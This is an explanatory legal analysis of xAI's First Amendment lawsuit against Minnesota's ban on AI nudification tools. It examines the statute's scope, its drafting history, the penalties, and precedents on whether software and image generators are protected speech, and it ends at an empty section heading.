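# xAI's First Amendment arguments against Minnesota's ban on AI nudification tools

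## The dispute and the legal tests it turns on

*X.AI LLC v. Ellison* is a federal lawsuit over a Minnesota law that makes companies liable when people use their software to turn a picture of a real person into a realistic fake nude. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has been part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX since February 2026, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, whose office enforces the law. It filed the suit in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota on 27 July 2026, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The law took effect on 1 August, but the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, blocked enforcement on 2 October while xAI's appeal proceeds, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). No later ruling had appeared in the news by November.

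### Nudification and Grok Imagine

A nudification tool takes a photograph of a clothed person and produces a version in which the person appears undressed. The software invents a body, because it cannot recover what lies under the clothes, and fits it to the face, pose and lighting of the original, often well enough that a stranger would take the result for a real photograph. Decades ago, anyone with patience and an image editor could do this by hand, but it now takes a few seconds and requires no skill.

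On 19 February 2026, a Minnesota House committee heard from three women whose pictures the same man had put through nudification software. The state's main brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), summarises their testimony. Jessica Guistolise, who had trusted the man for over 20 years, testified that he took a family photo from her private Facebook account and had also made pornographic images of more than 80 other women. She does not know where the images of her are, so she expects to have to tell future employers about them. Megan Hurley, who had never taken or exchanged a nude picture, missed two months of work and went into debt. RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, told the committee that more than 24 million people used "nudify" apps in a single month and that, in one study, fewer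 than half of the apps asked about consent. Those figures come from an advocacy group's handout, but the district judge called the harm itself "undisputed".

Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for generating and editing images and short videos from requests in ordinary language, is a broader product than these apps. A user uploads a picture, types what should change, and gets the new picture within seconds. xAI cites colouring pages and restored family photographs as examples of its use. But a tool that can change a person's coat to a raincoat can also replace it with a bikini or bare skin, unless its maker blocks such requests. Much of the legal argument starts from that fact, because the Minnesota law applies to any website, application or program that lets a user nudify a picture, even if it has other uses.

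In January 2026, people used a new Grok image-editing feature on the social network X to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) repeats an estimate that they made about three million in eleven days. Governments around the world objected. According to *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026), xAI responded by announcing technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such edits in places where local law forbids them. By late March, RAINN had raised the episode with a second Minnesota House committee.

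### The law and the complaint

The bill, House File 1606, passed the House on 23 April by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate on 29 April by 65 to 0. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May. Jess Hanson, its author in the House, later called nudification "simply an indefensible tool of AI" in the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The wide margins don't affect whether the law violates the First Amendment, which limits what majorities may enact, but the district judge counted them in the state's favour when he weighed the public interest.

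Levy and Ortutay describe Minnesota's law as the first of its kind in the country. Other state and federal laws on sexual deepfakes typically punish the person who uses a tool, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 also requires websites and apps to set up a process for removing such images. A 2025 Texas law covers owners of sites and apps, but only those who knew that the person depicted had not consented or who failed to remove the image promptly when told of it. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* subjects companies to a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the state need not prove that the company knew anything about the image.

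xAI's case rests on a single count, under the First Amendment. The company accepts that Minnesota may act against people who distribute AI-generated nudes of real people without their consent. Its objection, in words that Levy and Ortutay quote, is that the law "extends far beyond that goal." The law covers images whose subject agreed to them, and even images that the subject made. Its list of intimate parts takes in the inner thigh, which people show in public every day. It has no exception for satire, art, journalism or medicine, and no safe harbour for a company that tried in good faith to prevent the image. Narrower laws, xAI adds, already deal with distribution. From this the company draws two conclusions: that Minnesota is restricting speech because of its content and cannot meet the strict test for doing so, and that the law covers so much lawful speech that a court should strike down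 the whole.

xAI's own rules put it in an odd position. Its terms of service forbid users to nudify real people, it says that it suspends accounts that break the rule, and it has begun to sue users whom it accuses of getting around its technical blocks. In court, then, the company is defending a freedom that it largely denies its customers. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, explained its reasoning in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*: if a single image can cost half a million dollars regardless of what the company knew or did to prevent it, there is no business case for offering the tool in Minnesota at all. On that account the speech at risk is mostly the harmless kind, which would disappear along with the product.

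xAI could have pleaded more than it did. It does not claim that the law is too vague for a company to know what it forbids. Nor does it invoke Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for content that others supply. It does not argue that federal law preempts the Minnesota law (that is, displaces it), or that Minnesota is unlawfully burdening commerce between the states by regulating a product that people use nationwide. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, lists the First Amendment as the only legal theory. If the speech argument fails, the suit has nothing else to stand on unless xAI amends it.

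### How a court works through a speech claim

Courts take a claim like this in a more or less fixed order, and the two sides disagree at almost every step.

The first question is whether the law affects speech, and if so, whose. The First Amendment protects words, pictures, films and some conduct that expresses an idea, such as burning a flag, but it does not protect every activity that involves words or images. If a city fined a copy shop for printing a customer's flyer, the flyer would be the customer's speech, and a court would have to decide whether the fine also threatened the shop's own freedom of speech. If it threatened only the customer's, the court would have to decide whether the shop's owner could argue on the customer's behalf. Lawyers call permission to do so third-party standing.

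With Grok, it is harder to say who holds the speech right, because the image doesn't exist until the software makes it. Kosseff said the right could belong to the company, the person who writes the prompt, or the person who receives the image. He guessed that it belongs to some combination of them, and he expected courts to take quite a few years to give clear guidance. Minnesota argues that xAI has no speech of its own in the case and no standing to assert its users' rights. A court that agreed could stop there, without considering whether the legislature drew the law well.

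The First Amendment does not protect obscenity or child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and both categories matter in this case. Under the Supreme Court's test, material is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way by community standards, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Nudity alone does not meet that test, so a fake picture of a topless adult often will not meet it either. A state may ban sexual images of real children whether or not they are obscene. In its brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office places AI-generated pornographic images of children in the same category, relying on *New York v. Ferber*, a 1982 decision about films of actual children.

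The state also argues that the First Amendment does not protect "revenge porn", meaning sexual images shared without the subject's consent, and cites a 2020 Minnesota Supreme Court decision. This is not settled law. Many nonconsensual fakes of adults are neither obscene nor CSAM, so if revenge porn is not its own category of unprotected speech, Minnesota has to justify banning these fakes under one of the ordinary tests.

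Which test applies depends on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of what the speaker says. A town rule against loudspeakers in the park after ten at night is content-neutral, because it applies whether the loudspeaker carries a sermon or a dance tune. A rule against only those loudspeakers that carry election speeches is content-based. One sign of a content-based rule is that an officer has to listen to the speech before deciding whether anyone broke the rule, although the Supreme Court has held that a law may require some look at the speech and still be content-neutral. xAI points out that whether an image violates the Minnesota law depends on what the image shows. The state replies that the law regulates a feature of a tool.

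The park's general curfew on loudspeakers would face intermediate scrutiny. The town must show that the rule serves a substantial interest, in this case sleep, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The rule need not be the least restrictive one possible. A ten o'clock curfew on loudspeakers would probably pass, but a ban on all conversation in the park after ten would not.

The ban on election speeches would face strict scrutiny, which requires the town to prove that the ban serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A limit on volume would protect the neighbours' sleep equally well, so the ban fails. Laws seldom survive strict scrutiny, though the Supreme Court has insisted that some do. This is why lawyers argue at such length about whether a law is content-based.

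Under either test, the dispute is mostly about how the state pursues its interest, because xAI does not deny that the state has something worth protecting. How much xAI has conceded is less clear than the state suggests. The attorney general's brief claims that xAI "openly concedes" a compelling interest, but in the passage it quotes, xAI acknowledges only a "legitimate interest in prohibiting the dissemination" of fake nudes without consent. Under these tests, a "legitimate" interest is weaker than a "compelling" one, and disseminating an image is different from creating it. The district judge, Donovan Frank, read the concession more broadly, writing that xAI does not dispute the state's interest in curbing the "generation" of such images. The difference will matter when a court compares the Minnesota law with the alternatives. If the injury happens when the software produces the image,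 as Minnesota maintains, a law against sharing comes too late to prevent it. If most of the injury comes from sharing, such a law might be enough, while restricting less lawful speech.

Finally, if the law is valid for some images and invalid for others, a court would have to decide how much of it to strike down. For example, a town might ban posters that "alarm passers-by" in order to deal with threats, then fine a woman for a poster about a war. She could bring an as-applied challenge, arguing that the ordinance cannot lawfully be applied to her poster. If she wins, the town can still enforce it against threats. She could also bring a facial challenge, asking the court to strike down the whole ordinance. Outside speech cases, a facial challenge is very hard to win because the challenger generally has to show that the law has no valid application.

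Speech cases have a rule more generous to challengers, known as overbreadth. Courts strike down an entire law if it punishes a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate reach. The rule addresses the chilling effect, in which people who fear a penalty keep quiet and so never bring the law before a court that could correct it. If the poster ordinance covers a hundred political posters for every real threat, it is overbroad. If it covers a hundred real threats for every political poster, it stands, and the woman with the war poster can challenge only its application to her own poster.

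xAI's challenge is mainly a facial one, and the company brought it before anyone had enforced the law. The state treats that timing as fatal to any as-applied claim. For the facial claim, xAI carries the burden of showing what share of the law's reach is unconstitutional, and a handful of sympathetic examples may not be enough. The court must also consider any narrower reading of the statute that Minnesota's courts or enforcement agencies have put forward, which gives the attorney general a way to save the law by giving up some of its reach. And a win for xAI at this early stage need not help other companies. In its emergency motion, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 31 July records, xAI asked the judge to bar enforcement only against xAI.

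## What the Minnesota law forbids

Before a court can decide whether Minnesota's Section 325E.91 punishes too much lawful speech, it has to work out which pictures it covers. The two sides disagree about what parts of the law mean, and the state's brief appears inconsistent on at least one point.

### Who must not do what

The main prohibitions apply to any "person who owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service", and in legal usage a person can be a company. The law sets no minimum size and is not limited to businesses, so a hobbyist who posts a free program for download has the same duties as xAI. Neither may nudify an image or video on a user's behalf, or allow a user to access, download or use the service to do so.

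The law also bars anyone from advertising or promoting a service that does these things. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, RAINN had told legislators that nudification services advertise on mainstream social media with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want". A network that carries such an ad might still be able to invoke Section 230, because the legislature added a clause that leaves the federal law's protections unchanged.

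xAI reads the law as imposing strict liability, meaning liability that does not depend on what the company knew or intended. One could resist that reading by leaning on the word "allow". The owner of a swimming pool who padlocks the gate has hardly allowed the boys who climb over it to swim, and xAI, which forbids nudification and tries to block it, might say the same of users who get round its filters. But the second prohibition has no "allow" in it. When a request gets past the filters, xAI's own system produces the picture, and that looks a good deal like nudifying an image on behalf of a user. Nor does the state offer xAI this way out. In answer to the complaint about strict liability, its brief argues that xAI evidently knows how to identify and count illegal uses of Grok and cannot "play the proverbial ostrich".

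The law does not apply to the person who requests the image, or to anyone who later sends it round a school. Representative Drew Roach, who opposed the bill, objected in the House debate that the state was attacking "a software, a manufacturer" when it should go after the perpetrators, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin*. He added that the bill would not stop anyone who could make the images by hand. Hanson replied that the state does pursue perpetrators but that the law "is not strong enough to catch a lot of them". Erin Maye Quade, the bill's Senate sponsor, went further in RAINN's *Minnesota legislature passes bill to ban nudification apps*, arguing that the only way to protect Minnesotans is to make companies block this use of their products.

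A separate bill, *HF 5114* (2026), would apply to people who use nudification tools. Introduced in the Minnesota Legislature in May, it repeats the definition of "nudify" but covers only someone who nudifies a picture intentionally and who knows or has reason to know that the subject did not consent. Section 325E.91 contains neither condition. The maximum sentence under the bill would be two years in prison and a $4,000 fine.

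### What counts as nudifying

A picture falls under the ban only if it shows an identifiable individual's intimate part that was "not depicted in an original unaltered image or video". The picture must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual, which excludes an obvious cartoon. A photograph of a topless woman that someone has only brightened isn't covered either, because the original already showed her breasts.

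This works well enough when a user uploads a picture of a clothed person, but less well when Grok generates a picture from a written request, because nobody can then point to the original. The words "altered or generated" suggest that the legislature meant to include such pictures, perhaps because a part that no original shows is "not depicted" in one. But if a newspaper once photographed the same person in swimming trunks, an original showing the chest exists, and the definition doesn't settle whether a company could successfully argue that the new picture reveals nothing that the original didn't.

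A person is identifiable if she or anyone else can recognise her from the image, or if personal information displayed with it identifies her. A woman is therefore identifiable in a faceless picture with her name underneath, or in one where only she recognises her tattoo. Legislators added this definition after the March version of the bill, the Minnesota House of Representatives' *H.F. No. 1606* (2026), which uses the term without defining it.

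The law exempts any service that "requires the technical skill of a user" to nudify an image, and it defines technical skill as a substantial application of a human creator's own technological or artistic skill and judgment. The exemption depends on how much skill the service requires, regardless of how much a particular user applies. If Grok would nudify an image for anyone who asked, the exemption would not apply even to an illustrator who spent a weekend refining one picture in it. The state gives Photoshop as an example of a tool that people may still use, which must be right for someone who paints with a brush. But Photoshop now has a feature that fills in part of a picture from a typed description, and the legislature did not settle whether a court should judge such a program as a whole or feature by feature.

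An earlier draft amendment of 18 February from the Minnesota House of Representatives (2026) covered only intimate parts created by AI, machine learning or automated processes "without substantial human intervention". Eight days later, a new draft from the Minnesota House of Representatives (2026) replaced that condition with the exemption for technical skill. The attorney general's brief describes the law as a ban on "AI-based nudification technology", but the enacted text never mentions AI. It applies to any tool, AI or not, that undresses people without requiring skill.

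The text never mentions consent either, though the law's supporters talk as if it did. Hanson told the House that nudification features let users create "non-consensual, unauthorized deep fakes", and Maye Quade warned of "non-consensual porn". Griffith (2026), in *Elon Musk’s AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban*, likewise described a ban on technology that creates sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Adding a clause like the one in HF 5114 would have made these descriptions accurate.

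The company breaks the law as soon as the image exists, even if the user never shares it and deletes it a minute later. The law has no safe harbour, so a company whose filter stops 9,999 requests out of 10,000 still commits a violation with the one that gets through.

### How the inner thigh came into the law

The bill originally listed fewer body parts. The Minnesota Senate's *S.F. No. 1119* (2025), the companion to the House bill, took its definition of "intimate part" from section 604.32, the state's civil statute on sexual deepfakes. It was otherwise harsher than the law that passed. It joined the two tests with "or", so a crude alteration that fooled nobody would have counted as nudification, and it set a minimum penalty of $500,000.

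In March 2025 the Minnesota Senate Judiciary and Public Safety Committee (2025) replaced everything after the bill's enacting clause. It changed "or" to "and", which narrowed the bill considerably, and made $500,000 a maximum. But it also took a new definition of "intimate part" from section 609.341, which defines terms for Minnesota's sex crimes. That definition "includes" the groin and primary genital area, the buttocks, the inner thigh and the breast "of a human being" (Minnesota Legislature, *2025 Minnesota Statutes*, 2025).

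The list of intimate parts suits the criminal law it came from, which has to settle where one person may not touch another. Touching a stranger's inner thigh can be a crime whatever the victim is wearing. Section 325E.91 deals with what a picture shows, and runners and swimmers show their inner thighs in public. The words "of a human being" also cover men and women alike, which protects everyone equally in a law about touching but arguably makes a man's bare chest an intimate part in a law about pictures. The list may also be incomplete, since courts usually treat "includes" as introducing examples, whereas "means" would introduce a full definition.

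It is unclear why the committee changed the definition. The Minnesota Senate Judiciary and Public Safety Committee's *Minutes* (2025) record one witness, an amendment moved by Senator Clare Oumou Verbeten and a voice vote, but give no reason. One argument for the new definition is that some of the edits that caused the outcry in January 2026 put real people in revealing clothing, and a definition limited to nudity would miss most of those.

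In a footnote, the attorney general's office points out that the meaning of "intimate part" is a question of Minnesota law, on which the Minnesota Supreme Court has the last word. The office says that if the federal judge finds no clear guidance, he or she should certify the question, which means sending it to that court and using its answer.

Certification could help the state with one word on the list, "breast". The Minnesota court might hold that the word means a woman's breast in this law, which would exclude pictures of shirtless men unless they showed another listed part. The court would have much more trouble removing "inner thigh", since the list names it explicitly, and it could not create an exception for consent through any reading of "intimate part".

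### Five images

Suppose a boy uploads a classmate's prom photograph to Grok and gets back a realistic nude. The law clearly covers this image because the girl is identifiable, the original did not show her breasts, and viewers would believe the ones in the image are hers. The company is liable even if the boy shows the image to nobody, but the boy himself is not liable under this law. Legislators had read reports of boys doing exactly this with "nudification" apps and passing the results round at lunch, and for the state, such cases are close to the reason the law exists. xAI does not cite this kind of image as an example of the law's overreach.

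More surprisingly, the parties also agree that the law covers a picture of a man in a suit edited to show him in a swimsuit. xAI cites such pictures as proof that the law extends to images without nudity. The attorney general defends that reach, arguing that a competitive swimmer who appears in a Speedo has chosen to present himself that way, whereas a man photographed fully clothed has not, and editing the second man into a Speedo injures his dignity. The law, the attorney general writes, "only reaches the latter". The law's text supports this shared reading, since a Speedo leaves the inner thighs and chest bare. The law would not cover an edit that put the same man in a wetsuit. Its coverage does not depend on whether the result is sexual or whether the man would mind.

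Next, an adult woman uploads a photograph of herself and asks for a nude version. xAI reads the law as forbidding Grok to make it. The state replies that xAI "assumes that the Nudification Ban bars something it does not", because the woman remains free to undress and take a photograph. But xAI's complaint was that Grok may not make the picture for her, and the text supports that reading. The definition of an identifiable individual expressly includes someone whom only "the person depicted" can recognise, and nothing in the text exempts a willing subject. Taken literally, the law would even let her sue xAI for making the picture she had asked for, though she would struggle to prove that it had harmed her.

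It is less clear whether the law covers political images. President Donald Trump posted an AI-generated image of himself, the vice president, several cabinet members and an unknown woman in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. In the complaint, which Griffith quotes, xAI argues that the image depicts the breasts of at least the president, the vice president, the interior secretary and the woman, and that a company whose tool made it would therefore have broken the law. The state denies this, arguing in its brief that the realism test "fully exempts parody and satire" because parody is by definition something nobody could reasonably take as stating facts about a person.

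One difficulty with the state's answer is that the test depends on whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether the scene took place. Someone can know that the vice president never waded into the pool and still believe that his chest looks like that. The state could respond that a viewer who sees the joke knows the whole picture is fabricated, including the chest, and so believes nothing about the chest. That reading is possible, but it would also exempt pictures on a website that labels them as AI fakes, because visitors know that those bodies are invented too. It would be strange for a law against nudification to allow those pictures.

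The state's brief also creates a difficulty for its claim that parody is exempt. One of xAI's hypothetical examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. Just before claiming the exemption, the state describes that picture as "perfectly acceptable so long as it is generated without the use of automatic tools". If the law exempted all satire, the choice of tool would not matter. The state therefore seems to concede that Grok could not lawfully make the strongman picture, and the men in the reflecting pool are shirtless too. Unless the reflecting pool picture is too crude to fool anyone about the bodies, xAI has the stronger argument under the law's current text. If the software invented the unknown woman, however, she is not an individual anyone could identify.

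xAI's other political example shows two governors as sumo wrestlers. The state denies that the law covers this one as well, assuming that it is the picture the brief describes as politicians in a boxing ring. A sumo wrestler's belt leaves the chest, the buttocks and the inner thighs bare, so a ruling that "breast" means a woman's breast would not help here. The realism test might. If the picture puts the governors' heads on enormous bodies that are plainly not their own, a reasonable person would not believe that the buttocks belong to them, and the picture falls outside the law on anybody's reading. If it gives them plausible bodies, it is in the same position as the reflecting pool. Two pictures that make much the same kind of joke could therefore come out differently because of how well the software matched a body to a face.

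Whether a law with this scope violates the First Amendment depends partly on how common such pictures are compared with the fake nudes.

### What a violation can cost

The law allows a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so ten uses could cost a company up to $5 million, and 100,000 uses up to $50 billion. Griffith wrote that the law "imposes a $500,000 fine" each time, but that is closer to the Senate bill as introduced, under which ten uses would have cost at least $5 million. Under the law as enacted, a court could set a far smaller sum, and a company's precautions might well persuade it to. But the legislature listed no factors for the court to weigh, so a company deciding whether to offer an image editor in Minnesota has little besides the maximum for estimating what it might owe.

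It is also unclear how to count violations. Suppose someone downloads an app once, opens it five times and makes 20 fake nudes. That could be 20 violations if only the pictures count, 26 if the download and each opening count too, or six if the download counts and each session is one "use". At the maximum rate, the lowest and highest counts differ by $10 million for a single user.

None of the penalty money goes to the person in the picture. The legislature first directed it to grants for organisations that serve crime victims, but a later act changed this, and the money now goes into the state's victims of crime account, according to *Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026).

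The person in the picture can sue the company herself, without finding out who made the request. RAINN told the legislature that more than half of victims do not know the perpetrator's identity. A court may award up to three times her actual damages, including damages for mental anguish. If she proves $100,000 in lost wages and distress, for example, she could recover $300,000, plus punitive damages and her legal fees. She can also ask for an injunction. If she lives in Minnesota, she may file in her own county, even against a company based elsewhere.

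The original bill let any "individual injured by a violation" bring such a suit. A Senate committee's 2025 rewrite limited that right to the person depicted, so a parent or husband harmed by the image has no claim of their own under this section. The law applies only to claims that arose on or after 1 August 2026, so it does not cover the three women who testified for it in February.

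## Whether providing an image generator is protected speech

The Minnesota law places its duties on whoever supplies the software, and xAI is the only plaintiff. The company therefore has to show either that supplying an image generator is itself an exercise of free speech, or that it may go to court on behalf of the people who use one. Its argument for the first runs roughly like this:

1. Pictures are speech, even when they contain no words.
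2. The First Amendment protects making a picture as fully as it protects sharing one.
3. A new medium receives the same protection as an old one.
4. A state may not restrict speech indirectly, by burdening the tools that people need to produce it.
5. A law that penalises a company for supplying an image generator therefore restricts speech.

### From pictures to the tools that make them

Minnesota accepts that people can express themselves in pictures, but its Attorney General's Office argues that nudity is not "inherently expressive", a phrase it takes from *City of Erie v. Pap's A.M.* (2000). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a public nudity ban that required club dancers to wear pasties and a G-string. That ruling concerned conduct rather than pictures. In *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975), the Court struck down an ordinance that stopped drive-in cinemas from showing films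 with bare breasts or buttocks on screens visible from the street. Pictures of nudity are therefore protected, unless they are obscenity, CSAM or something else outside the First Amendment.

xAI relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) for its premise about making pictures. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors, and said in a footnote that it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech. California's law did not restrict creating games, but the Eighth Circuit reached much the same result in a Minnesota case, *Ness v. City of Bloomington* (2021). Sally Ness wanted to film children from a mosque's school in a public park to document what she regarded as overuse of the park, but a city ordinance forbade recording a child there without a parent's consent.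 The court held that the city could not apply the ordinance to her, because making a recording is a step towards the speech that follows it.

That reasoning fits a user who wants to post a satirical picture of a governor better than it fits a man who makes a nude image of a colleague to look at alone, since no speech follows in the second case. But it would be odd if the First Amendment protected a newspaper column but not a private diary, and the broader remark in *Brown* also covers material that is never shared.

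The premise about new media also comes from *Brown*, where the Court wrote that the basic principles of free speech do not vary when a new medium appears. Minnesota answers with *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), which let the government penalise a radio station for an indecent monologue because broadcasting was "uniquely pervasive". This answer is weak because radio reached children in their homes without anyone asking for the programme, whereas Grok produces a picture only on request. The Court also refused to extend the broadcasting rule to the internet in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). Even so, *Brown* is not enough to support xAI's argument. The games in that case had characters, dialogue and plots that their makers had written. The Court had no reason to consider a product whose maker supplies no story and learns what the picture will show only when a customer asks for it.

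xAI's argument depends mostly on the premise about tools. Its main authority for that premise is *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which concerned a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publications used. In the 1970s, the state exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a handful of large publishers paid anything. The company that published the *Minneapolis Star* and the *Minneapolis Tribune* paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down, even though ink is not itself speech and the tax applied regardless of what the papers printed. A government that can impose a special tax on a newspaper's ink can use that tax to threaten the newspaper.

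But the plaintiff in the 1983 case was the newspaper. Suppose instead that Minnesota had forbidden a manufacturer to sell ink to newspapers. The ban would plainly restrict speech, and a court would treat it that way if a newspaper sued. It's much less obvious that the manufacturer would have lost any freedom of speech of its own. The 1983 decision supports the claim that a burden on tools can be a burden on speech, but not that the speech belongs to whoever makes the tools. The decision also depended on the state singling out the press, and the Court accepted that newspapers must pay ordinary taxes like anyone else.

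*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) is a more awkward precedent for xAI. The Supreme Court struck down limits on what candidates and their supporters could spend on political campaigns, reasoning that almost every way of reaching a mass audience costs money. That helps xAI, because it means that restricting the means of speaking can restrict speech. But the Court upheld limits on contributions to candidates. It said that giving money to a campaign has some expressive value as a sign of support, but that turning the money into political debate "involves speech by someone other than the contributor." A company that supplies an image generator looks more like the contributor than the candidate, because it provides the means and someone else decides what to say. A contributor also shows support for a candidate, whereas xAI endorses nothing by letting a user make an image.

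The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that xAI "is not engaging in speech" when it builds a platform. It says the cases xAI cites all involved parties "that were themselves engaged in speech", such as a newspaper, political donors and candidates, and, in *Murdock v. Pennsylvania* (1943), people going door to door with religious literature, whom a town had required to pay for a licence. The office also argues that offering the product to the public is not itself a message, unlike displaying a flag with a peace symbol taped to it in *Spence v. Washington* (1974), and notes that xAI does not appear to claim that it is.

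This describes the cited cases accurately but is too broad as a general rule. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court let a bookseller, who had not written the books he sold, invoke the First Amendment against an ordinance that punished him for stocking an obscene book even if he had never read it. The Court worried that he would stock only books he had inspected, leaving the public with fewer to choose from. Businesses that make things to order can also be speakers. In *Telescope Media Group v. Lucero* (2019), the Eighth Circuit held that a Minnesota couple who proposed to make wedding films for paying customers would be speaking through those films, even though the customers would have some say in the result. The filmmakers would keep the final editorial judgment, deciding what to shoot and how to cut it.

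xAI can use both cases, though neither fits exactly. A bookseller offers finished works and can in principle read them first. The film-makers look at every shot. Nobody at xAI looks at a picture before the user gets it, and the company could not run the service in its present form if somebody did. The bookseller's case is the closer of the two, because the Court protected him largely for the sake of his customers. On that view, xAI's claim is strongest when it stops insisting that Grok's pictures are its own.

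### What the cases about computer code decided

The state's other argument is that Grok Imagine is a functional product. xAI's own complaint lends this some support by calling Grok Imagine a "tool" and a "product" and describing its output as "images and videos that users create". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office also cites *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit said that tools for helping others to communicate are not themselves content. However, the court was explaining why Section 230 made a website immune from a lawsuit over its users' posts, not deciding whether the First Amendment protected the website. The state's better authorities concern computer code.

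The oldest case is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Film studios had encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could read them. A Norwegian teenager and others wrote a program, DeCSS, that removed the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program on the magazine's website with an article about it. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing tools for breaking digital locks, and Corley argued in response that code is speech.

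The Second Circuit partly agreed with Corley. It reasoned that code conveys information, because programmers read it and learn from it. But code can also make a computer do something with almost no human intervention, while a recipe needs a person to follow it. The court held that the copyright law targeted this "functional capability", not the information. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or linking to it.

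Minnesota can cite *Corley* for the principle that a state may regulate what software does even if the software is also a kind of writing. Its case is easier than the studios' in one respect, because Corley was publishing code for people to read, while users of Grok Imagine never see its code. But the function that troubled the Second Circuit was unlocking, which expresses nothing. DeCSS only removed the encryption from an existing film, whereas Grok produces a new picture. If producing pictures is a "function" and therefore outside the First Amendment, it is hard to see why printing would not be outside it too. *Corley* also does not support the state's claim that a court can end its analysis before reaching any First Amendment test, since the Second Circuit applied one and the studios had to satisfy it.

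*Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2024) concerned the same copyright law. Matthew Green, a computer security researcher, and Andrew Huang, an inventor who wanted to sell a device for saving and editing protected video, argued that the law was overbroad because people need to break digital locks for lawful purposes such as criticism and teaching. The D.C. Circuit rejected their facial challenge. It compared selling tools for breaking digital locks to selling "lock picks for breaking into bookstores", which it distinguished from reading the books inside.

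An image generator is more like a printing press than a lock pick, because customers use it to make new images rather than to reach books that are already in a shop. Some of those images may be vile, and the state may be entitled to stop people from making them, but the generator still has a connection with expression that a lock pick lacks. Minnesota could strengthen the lock pick comparison by focusing on the nudification capability alone, which is how it describes its law, and arguing that the typical user expresses little by asking for a classmate without her clothes. That description is fair to the worst uses, but less fair to a request for two governors in a sumo ring, which uses the same capability.

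The state borrows another example from *Green*, about a fifth-grade teacher who wants to show her class an extract from a DVD. The challengers said that the copyright law stopped her from bypassing the DVD's copy protection to copy the extract. The court replied that she could show the same scene by using a DVD player with a fast-forward button. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that, in the same way, an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one with a camera. The analogy fits her case fairly well, but a satirist who can't draw or use an image editor has no comparable alternative, since the governors are unlikely to agree to be photographed. In any case, the existence of another way to speak affects how heavy a burden is but doesn't show that there is no burden.

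In the third case, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns challenged New Jersey, which makes it a crime to distribute such files to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The Third Circuit ruled against the company, but Minnesota has described the ruling in two ways. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), filed on 31 July, cited it for the point that the plaintiff "did not allege" that its code was expressive. Two weeks later, the state's main brief cited it as a decision that code for printing guns is "not expressive". The first description is much narrower, because a plaintiff can often add a missing allegation to its complaint.

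Minnesota similarly complains that xAI has not alleged any expressive qualities in Grok Imagine apart from what users ask for. If that is the defect, xAI could try to fix it by describing how its engineers shape the look of the pictures. The facts of the gun case are otherwise a poor match. A file for a printed gun is dangerous because it produces a gun, which would be just as dangerous if nobody ever looked at it. A fake nude injures its subject because of what it shows and whom it seems to show. The victims testified to the legislature about other people seeing, or possibly having seen, a picture. This difference makes the comparison with a gun hard to sustain, though whether it also makes the law content-based is a separate dispute.

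All three cases allow a state to regulate software for what it does, but the software in them did not make pictures or text for a human audience. Minnesota could fairly answer that no court had such a product before it in 2001, and that the principle should extend to one. Several judges have recently extended it to social media. In March 2026, a Minnesota trial court let the state's suit over TikTok's addictive features go ahead, treating the features as conduct. In California, TikTok, Meta and YouTube argued that limits on personalised feeds for children burdened their own and their users' free speech. Davila (2026) refused to block those limits in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that had sided with California, reported the order as a finding that addictive features are not protected speech.

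A judge within the Eighth Circuit has reached the opposite conclusion. An Arkansas law barred social media companies from running algorithms or building features that might lead people into eating disorders, drug purchases or suicide. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked the law because its prohibitions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech", according to MediaPost's *Arkansas Petitions To Reinstate Restrictions On Social Media Algorithms*. Arkansas has asked the Eighth Circuit to lift his injunction, arguing, much as Minnesota does, that the law regulates conduct. That appeal could settle much of the argument about functional features before the court finishes the Grok case. A feed differs from an image generator, though, because it arranges existing posts that people clearly wrote.

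### Whose speech a generated picture is

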